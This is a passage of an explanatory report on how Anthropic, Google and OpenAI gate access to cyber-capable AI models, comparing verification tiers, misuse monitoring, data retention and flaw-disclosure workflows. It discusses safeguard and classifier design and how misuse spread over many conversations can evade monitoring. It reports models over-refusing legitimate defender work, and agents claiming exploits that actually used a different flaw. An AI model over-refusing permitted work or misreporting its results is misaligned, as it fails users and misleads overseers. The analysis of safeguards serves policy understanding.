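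Confidentiality rules initially limited what partners could tell outsiders. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, described a revised policy that let partners share findings and best practices with security teams at other companies, regulators and the public. This was an important correction because organisations outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to look for the flaws themselves.

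Willison, an independent software developer, noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was probably justified in this case. He considered extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. He also said he would like OpenAI to take part, because its models were already good at finding flaws.

### From 50 organisations to 200

On 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to the project from more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations rely on.

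Anthropic said it chose partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, a criterion the framework calls criticality. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It then checked that each organisation met its security requirements, a test of what the framework calls maturity, before providing the model.

The 80-bed hospital would almost certainly have failed the first test, even though healthcare was now on the list. A company that sells patient-record software to thousands of hospitals might have passed. This approach makes sense if the goal is to fix shared software, because the vendor can repair a flaw for all its customers. It does less for hospitals whose main problem is a badly configured network or an uninstalled patch.

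Governments and public bodies also joined. Tech Brew counted the Pentagon among the early members, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Demand exceeded supply, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

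Some members could have passed the benefits on to many others, but their early work was more limited. Rapid7 sells security products and services, yet when it joined, Wade Woolwine, its senior director of product security, described the access as a chance to explore "internal defensive security workflows". Its customers would benefit only later, if what Rapid7 learned improved its products.

Anthropic did not think a hand-picked group would be enough. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so 200 members were at most 0.1% of the total. It also expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If Glasswing added 150 organisations every two months, it would still have fewer than 2,000 members by then.

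### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two share a base model but have different safeguards, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported. The same is true of the later 5.2 models. The public could use Fable 5 for ordinary programming and other work, while Opus 4.8 handled sensitive questions about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing members, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

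In its April announcement, Anthropic ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview, but not of later models in its class. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. On 2 June, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet. One week later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards meant to stop everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

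Anthropic probably managed this by giving up some precision. On 2 June, it had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise enough. When Fable 5 came out, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the model might refuse some legitimate security work. A filter that blocks most hacking requests is easier to build than one that distinguishes a defender's requests from an attacker's. Defenders whose requests were blocked gained little from the public release and still needed Mythos.

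The US government interrupted access to both models in June, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists a later announcement that Fable 5 was available again. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the restricted model, Mythos 5, had become available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes. Mythos 5 would also soon be part of partners' defensive tools. Customers who use the model through a code scanner can't as easily use it for other purposes. The same post announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, almost nine times the April donations.

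Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement for later models. On 1 September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks high-risk work such as penetration testing and writing exploits. But Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked cybersecurity requests about 60% less often than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, and that Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust.

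If both claims are right and users made similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary. But a more lenient filter would also block fewer requests, so the 60% figure alone doesn't show that the filter became more accurate. Anthropic would also have to show that the filter still catches as many harmful requests.

The restricted model also became cheaper. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives the standard price of Mythos 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview cost after the credits ran out. The lower price could matter as much as the admission rules to a small security team that passes the checks.

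### Three tiers from October

Until October, Anthropic ran two programmes for defenders. Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less restricted models. On 6 October, Anthropic merged them into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. This table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which now also cover Mythos 5.2.

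| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Default limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
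| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

The programme is closer to managing access than to denying it by default. The small hospital can now apply, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* mentions regional hospitals among the organisations eligible for Defense Access. The hospital would have to attest that its staff use more than a password to log in and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will also need a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys. These are reasonable demands, but a hospital with one IT administrator may struggle to meet them. If it wants a firm to test its network by attacking it, that firm has to submit its own application.

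The researcher can also apply for Defense Access. She has to show government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. She can then check whether a flaw is real and look for flaws in software whose makers pay for reports. She can't get permission to develop exploits more generally, because Anthropic doesn't accept individuals in the Red Team tier, however good their record.

Anthropic's choices of Glasswing members in April and June still affect who has the fewest restrictions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that existing members would move to Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already used. A new applicant has to show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews its application with the US government. An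 operating-system maker that joined in April therefore has an advantage over a similar company applying now, which might get only Red Team Access.

Anthropic also measured how much each tier's safeguards block. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges and ran each one five times per tier. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, practically the same as under Red Team Access.

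The technical safeguards in Red Team Access therefore did not hinder the model on this test. Anthropic says it still blocks a few actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise it relies on admitting the right people and noticing misuse. The four successes under Defense Access are also a concern, because individuals can join that tier and a dishonest member could keep trying. The published totals don't show whether all four came from one challenge, which would suggest a single gap, or from several. Anthropic ran the tests itself, using Opus 5.5 instead of the stronger Mythos 5.1.

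Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without data retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control, which could preserve a record without Anthropic holding it. Until then, Anthropic will have less evidence to examine if an exempt member's account is misused.

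Approval at any tier covers only an organisation's own systems by default. A security company needs separate permission to use Claude for its customers. It can offer a service in which its staff operate the model and check the results before handing them over. It can also apply to sell a defensive product in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely. For the small hospital, a security company's service could be more useful than an account of its own, because someone else would interpret the findings.

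### Google's thirteen-day restriction

Google has also released models to selected defenders first, but moved to a wider release much faster. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced the Fairwind Program for a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Google had already limited a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners, according to Security Affairs' *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI, a Specialized AI Model*.

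On 30 September, Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Fairwind vets organisations, allows only approved teams to use the model and forbids members from reselling or sharing access. Google had not yet given a date for a public release.

On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers would have access to the model. At first only paying customers could use it, although the page title called it "available for everyone". Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported that developers could pay to use it in their own software, while other people needed a subscription costing at least $20 a month in the United States.

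Fairwind members had Argon for 13 days before this wider release. Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, and the public still couldn't use Fable 5 for most hacking. In its May update, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, a flaw that a Fairwind member found on its first day with Argon would typically still be unpatched when the model became more widely available. This matters less if Argon is worse than Mythos Preview at finding flaws, or if Google gives Fairwind members capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. Engadget describes Fairwind as being for organisations that need Google's most advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests that membership is still worth having after the public release. But because Google uses the name Argon for both audiences, customers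 can't tell which restrictions apply from the name alone, whereas Anthropic's customers can tell from the names Fable and Mythos.

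## Admitting defenders by verification in OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI took applications from the start, whereas Anthropic began with a list of partners and only later invited applications. At first, though, OpenAI kept its most permissive models for invited users. When it expanded its programme in April 2026, OpenAI argued that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to rely on clear criteria and identity checks instead, and to automate more of the decisions over time.

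OpenAI can run the same identity check on thousands of applicants, and a hospital doesn't have to be well known to pass. A user who has shown a passport can't easily open a new account after OpenAI closes the old one, and investigators have a name if something goes wrong. But a passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do, so OpenAI combines the identity check with other requirements and asks for more of them before granting access to more permissive models.

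### From an identity check to two tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme as a pilot on 5 February. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal login details, and used classifiers to monitor for suspicious activity. It expected these measures to obstruct some legitimate work. Users who verified their identity would face fewer obstacles, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme.

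In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to provide further proof that they were defenders. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported that individuals could verify their identity on a website, while companies applied through an OpenAI account representative. The process for companies was therefore still less automated than OpenAI wanted.

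OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May for defenders of critical infrastructure. A stronger version followed in June, and Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described the model as available only to vetted security companies and researchers.

On 10 August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under Daybreak, its brand for cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for security, for work such as writing exploits and penetration testing. Defenders had been asking for this kind of access, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading AI companies' models.

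OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by 3 September. The 2,000 figure is about ten times the number of organisations in Project Glasswing in June, but it includes workspaces, and one organisation can have several. The announcement does not give separate figures for Blue and Red members.

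Passing OpenAI's checks for one model did not guarantee these users early access to its stronger models. In September, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and in November it offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers. OpenAI verifies many applicants but, much as Anthropic did, still chooses who first receives its most dangerous models.

### One applicant, alone and then with an employer

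If the independent researcher who has reported forty flaws applies for Daybreak, she must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. OpenAI requires her to secure her account before it checks her identity, because anyone who took over the account would also gain her permissions.

She has to register at least two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that proves she has it with her. A passkey stored on her phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because someone could copy it to another device. OpenAI then turns off password logins and sign-in codes sent by text or email. If she loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys, she may lose the account permanently.

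The next step is an identity check, which Willison (2026) described in April as a photograph of a government-issued ID, processed by the verification company Persona. OpenAI then weighs other factors, including her intended use, the risks, and her "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Her forty reports should help with that last factor, but it requires judgement, so it is hardly the objective criterion OpenAI promised in April. If her verification fails, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it, so she may never learn which of the published entry requirements she failed.

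She must also agree to use Daybreak only on systems that she owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. This is an attestation, a formal promise that OpenAI can't easily check, because nothing in a request to probe a web server proves that the server's owner agreed. In June, OpenAI said it would work with business customers and trusted partners to collect identifiers for the systems they run or protect. A safeguard could then compare a target with those identifiers instead of relying entirely on the user's word.

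Someone who applies on her own can get Daybreak Blue at most. OpenAI has made a few exceptions, but individuals can't apply for Red, so having an employer matters more than having a long record of finding flaws. The steps for individuals don't include proof of employment, and OpenAI checks employers only when an organisation applies.

Suppose she takes a job at a company that makes patient-record software. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the company fills in a form, and Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks before approving the company for Blue, Red or both. A large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval. For Red, the company must enforce single sign-on, so staff log in through the company's own system and the company can cut off her access when she leaves.

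After approval, a company's administrators still have to turn Daybreak on for the right people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user also has to switch it on before making a request. This lets the company limit looser safeguards to the few employees and tasks that need them. But a user who forgets to turn Daybreak off may give a powerful model more freedom than an ordinary programming job requires.

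Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. By default, the company must also give OpenAI a list of the network addresses from which its software will call the model. Someone who stole the company's API key could then use it only by sending requests through an approved network.

This addresses part of an objection in Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. If software needs a physical key every time it calls the model, someone has to be present, which makes automation harder. If it doesn't, an attacker who steals an active session can bypass the protection. OpenAI requires physical keys for individual accounts but lets a company's software use an API key from an approved project, which is more convenient but means the company has to guard the API key. OpenAI's onboarding guide mentions the network list only for GPT-6 Cyber, so a stolen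 API key for GPT-5.6-Cyber may be more useful to a thief.

OpenAI continues to monitor users after approving them. It can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which summarises a CyberScoop report.

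Users can also lose access without misusing anything. An individual who turns off the extra account security, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose Daybreak approval. Even after restoring the settings, she has to verify her identity again, and OpenAI may still turn her down. In August, OpenAI said it would require physical keys for all individual accounts from 1 September, but its help pages give existing users until 1 October. OpenAI may have postponed the rule for everyone or given only existing users an extra month.

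The verification process has failed at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in it, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of success. It apologised but did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the check, which matters because the programme depends on knowing who its users are.

### What OpenAI can't see

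Monitoring is easiest when the developer keeps a record of conversations, but some customers can't allow that. A bank may have promised its clients confidentiality, and a security team's requests may describe unfixed flaws. OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. It therefore can't review those conversations if it later suspects misuse.

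OpenAI can still run automated checks on each exchange as it happens, but a single exchange may look harmless. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives an example from an interview with Axios. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together the questions look more like preparation for a break-in, although a legitimate penetration tester might ask both.

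In April, OpenAI warned that it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request when customers reach its models through another company's platform. It has since made Daybreak available through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, but customers still need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI therefore knows which organisation it has admitted, but may know little about which employee is making a request or why.

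To address the missing records, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Channel Insider reported that Anthropic acknowledged the policy would be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). With zero retention, the customer stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. An automated system looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious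 it seems, but its staff can't read the conversations. The customer gets the full alert and can share the underlying records to explain itself or appeal.

This should catch some patterns that separate checks miss without giving OpenAI's staff access to confidential material, but it also leaves them with less evidence. If the system flags the patient-record company for planning an attack when its staff are testing their own product, the company can share its records to show this. A dishonest customer can refuse, and OpenAI then has to decide what to do based on the alert alone. OpenAI also lists attackers who coordinate across accounts as a risk, but its announcement doesn't explain how the system would connect accounts whose records belong to different customers.

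In August, OpenAI was still testing Private Safety Processing with early customers and planned to start introducing it more widely in September. By November, API projects with zero retention generally needed Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, and would then keep encrypted logs of their conversations.

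### Classifiers, refusals and skill

When the researcher asks for a working exploit, three things can prevent her from getting one. A classifier outside the model may block the request, or the model may refuse because of its training. Even if the model complies, it may not be capable enough to write one that works. OpenAI has changed each of these separately, so a customer told only that a tier offers "more access" can't tell which has changed.

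In May, OpenAI published an example of how removing classifiers can help. OpenAI asked for a proof of concept for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 flagged the conversation as a possible cybersecurity risk or offered a scanner instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. When OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a local test server.

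The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests, but the June version was also more capable than GPT-5.5. It scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding and demonstrating flaws in complex software, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, with scores of 85.6% and 81.8%. The two versions of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released six weeks apart under the same name, therefore posed different misuse risks.

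In August, OpenAI measured models' willingness more directly with its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, the share of advanced requests that a model answers. These include requests to combine several flaws, bypass a login or gain administrator privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

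Loosening the safeguards outside the model therefore made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly all of them. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed far more, although it came from an older generation. This difference is much more likely to come from training it to refuse less than from greater skill.

Blue can still be useful despite its low score, because OpenAI chose advanced, dual-use requests for this test and most defenders spend their time on other things. The React example from May shows that looser safeguards can matter a great deal for a defender checking whether a patch works. But someone who needs to write a chain of exploits gains very little from moving from no membership to Blue, compared with moving from Blue to Red.

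The test also doesn't measure whether the models answer correctly, so a model could score high by willingly providing exploits that don't work. OpenAI designed the test and ran it internally, and its announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't tell how much weight to give a difference of half a percentage point.

The test also can't show whether GPT-5.6-Cyber distinguishes honest requests from dishonest ones. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a Mac program that bypasses the computer's password prompts and decrypts cookies from the Chrome browser. This program could help a security team see what an intruder could steal, or help an intruder steal it. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both set-ups of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. A higher completion rate is an improvement only if the people asking are trustworthy, which the test assumes. A more useful test would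 include both authorised work and thinly disguised crime, and report the results for each separately.

ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI ran Astra on RemoteExploitBench with Daybreak Blue, which at the time left the model's standard safeguards in place. Astra's refusals on the benchmark therefore don't show how it would behave with Red access.

### Access through a security company's product

Many organisations will never apply to OpenAI, and some couldn't make good use of a model if they had access. They can instead buy a product from a security company that has access. That company needs more than ordinary Daybreak approval, which doesn't let a member resell its access, build Daybreak into a product for customers or use it for security services that it sells. A firm that tests other companies' networks therefore needs a different agreement, even if every client has given permission.

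In June, OpenAI set up a partner programme for such firms. Its first partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the internet company Cloudflare and the consultancy Accenture. They could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services, but their customers couldn't use the model directly. By September, partners were announcing more than 35 products and services that used Daybreak's cyber models.

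Under this arrangement, OpenAI vets the security company, which then decides which customers to serve. The company may be better placed than OpenAI to do this, because it has a contract with each customer and may already know which machines the customer owns. It could configure its product to work only on those machines, which would restrict use more firmly than a promise in an application form. However, OpenAI knows less about the people who ultimately benefit and depends on its partners to notice abuse.

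The 80-bed hospital could use such a product without handling security keys, API projects or network lists. But it would get only the features the security company chose to build, at whatever price the company set.

OpenAI has a separate scheme for organisations that can't afford this. On 3 September, the company committed $1 billion over six months, mostly to subsidise use of its own models, but also for training and technical help. In the United States, the scheme prioritises operators of essential services, such as water and electricity, along with local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Government bodies can apply for Daybreak through a separate route.

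The scheme includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides threat warnings and other security support to thousands of American public bodies. An initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders will get guided training and practical help along with access to Daybreak. This extra support is sensible because any verification system can admit a genuine water company that lacks staff who know what to do with a list of flaws.

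### Who could use Astra and GPT-6 Cyber by the end of November

OpenAI's rules for each tier had become complicated by 30 November, so the table simplifies the version on its help page. "Looser" means the model refuses fewer security requests, though some safeguards remain.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Looser | Looser |
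| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Looser only if the organisation also has Red approval | Looser |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Looser |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Looser |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Looser, with separate approval |

Access to a less restricted Astra has widened since OpenAI chose its small group of testers in September. By 21 November, any organisation with Red approval could get looser safeguards on Astra, and OpenAI said it was working on extending them to Blue customers.

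Nine days later, it had only partly done so. A Blue user could now get looser safeguards on Astra, but only inside an organisation that already had Red approval. The patient-record company could therefore give more of its staff a less restricted Astra without giving them models built for writing exploits. The independent researcher and organisations with only Blue approval gained nothing.

Blue members had also fallen further behind OpenAI's newest models. In August, they got looser safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best generally available model. By the end of November, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2, but the newest models with looser safeguards for members without Red approval were GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to The Vanguard USA, which cited TechCrunch, some researchers complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models.

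OpenAI also promised to expand access to GPT-6 Cyber over time. It may have approved more customers after the launch on 5 November, but its help page gives no figures. As of 30 November, Red organisations still needed separate approval to use the model.

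## What industry partners do with early access

Partners that get a cyber-capable model early mostly use it to search code for flaws. The model can produce a long list of suspected flaws in hours, but the list protects nobody until people check that each flaw is real, judge how serious it is, find out whether anyone has already reported it, write and test a fix, tell the right people, publish the fix and install it. In May 2026, six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that progress on software security was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, and no longer by finding them.

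### From a suspected flaw to a confirmed one

The first step is to reproduce the flaw, which means triggering it in a test copy of the software. Models can do much of this themselves. In October, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel with an early version of GPT-6 Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of AI agents reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Another group tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724.

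In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw instead of the one the agent was supposed to test. A maintainer who patched the flaw named in the report would have left the other one open. OpenAI tightened its instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

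The next step is to judge severity, which maintainers use to decide what to fix first. Models often overrate it. Outside reviewers confirmed that 1,587 flaws Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in open-source software were real, but they agreed with the rating for only 1,094. The other 31% were less serious. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from a foundation that supports open-source security, warns about both inflated severity scores and invented findings. People underrate flaws too. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reported that GPT-6 Cyber showed 30 known problems in Firefox to be more serious than expected.

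Someone also has to remove duplicate findings. OpenAI's agents wrote 1,169 working exploits for Linux, but many attacked the same flaw as another exploit. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reported that OpenAI grouped the exploits by the patches that would block them, which left 948 distinct flaws.

Duplicates are harder to spot when they come from different organisations, which can't see each other's unpublished findings. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

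### From a patch to a protected machine

The owner of the code normally writes the patch, increasingly with a model's help. In June, Anthropic said many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. OpenAI believes AI-written patches can work properly and fit a project's coding style, but only after a human expert has guided the revisions.

A patch can block one attack and miss a slightly different one, so someone has to test it. OpenAI suggests using its strongest models to look for ways around a patch before releasing it. Testers can also repeat the original attack. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik RouterOS, the software on a widely used family of network routers. OpenAI reports that after MikroTik released fixes, CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had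 observed.

Disclosure usually starts before there is a patch. By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer checks that each report from an automated system is accurate and reproducible before OpenAI sends it privately to the software's maker.

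A private report to one maker is not enough when thousands of products contain the same code. After a two-month response to the PHP flaws, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for such cases:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build and test a fix.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get an early warning. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for instance, while a distributor adapts the fix to an older version.
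3. The responders inform governments.
4. Once the plans are firm, maintainers warn more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Maintainers make the final decision on who gets an early warning of a flaw, based on how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Each extra recipient can protect more users but could also leak the flaw. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI would revisit the timetable if attackers started using the flaw, details leaked or a public patch revealed it.

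Installing updates is mostly up to people outside these programmes, and there are many to install. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and attributed the increase to AI discovery, according to The Next Web. The Linux kernel team published 432 CVEs, the catalogue entries for known flaws, in two days that month. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days* noted that administrators still had to work out which flaws affected their systems and which updates to install. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, replied that the kernel wasn't "special" and that all companies were realising they had to re-evaluate their approach.

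### Anthropic's results in May 2026

According to Anthropic's May update, about 50 partners searched mainly their own software and found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Several told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Anthropic didn't say how many of the ten thousand the partners had confirmed or fixed.

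It gave much more detail about the second effort, in which it used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table combines the update with figures for all severities from Anthropic's public dashboard, which the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reported in June.

| Stage | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 6,202 |
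| Candidates that people assessed | not given | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | not given | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | not given | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported, 175 had only the model's own severity rating, because some maintainers asked for findings without waiting for a review. The 530 are therefore not a subset of the 1,094 above.

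Much of the delay came before maintainers heard about the flaws. People had assessed only 28% of the candidate flaws that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic also had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws, more than it had reported so far. Sending reports faster wouldn't necessarily have helped, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down while they designed patches.

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If the dashboard figures date from about the same time, they had patched only about 2% of the less serious ones, which suggests that they were fixing the worst flaws first. Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were recent, some projects publish fixes without announcing them, and the reports added work for maintainers who were already overloaded.

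The flaws that remain open will probably take longer to patch, on average, than the two weeks Anthropic estimated for serious flaws. That estimate presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the 455 that Anthropic still counted as open.

Organisations can fix their own code faster than open-source projects can. Claude Security customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The 2,100 figure includes flaws of unknown severity, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 did more for security than Mythos Preview.

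### Two rounds on Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, controls every step from checking a report to sending out an update. According to Anthropic, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In the open-source scan, by contrast, far more flaws have been found than fixed.

Firefox still had flaws after that search. In November, OpenAI reported that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more previously unknown ones, all of which Mozilla classified as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, told OpenAI that the model had found them even after Mozilla had hardened the browser using several generations of advanced models. Partners therefore can't treat a clean result from one model as permanent. Whenever a stronger model arrives, attackers may use it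 to search the same code, and partners may have to search that code again too.

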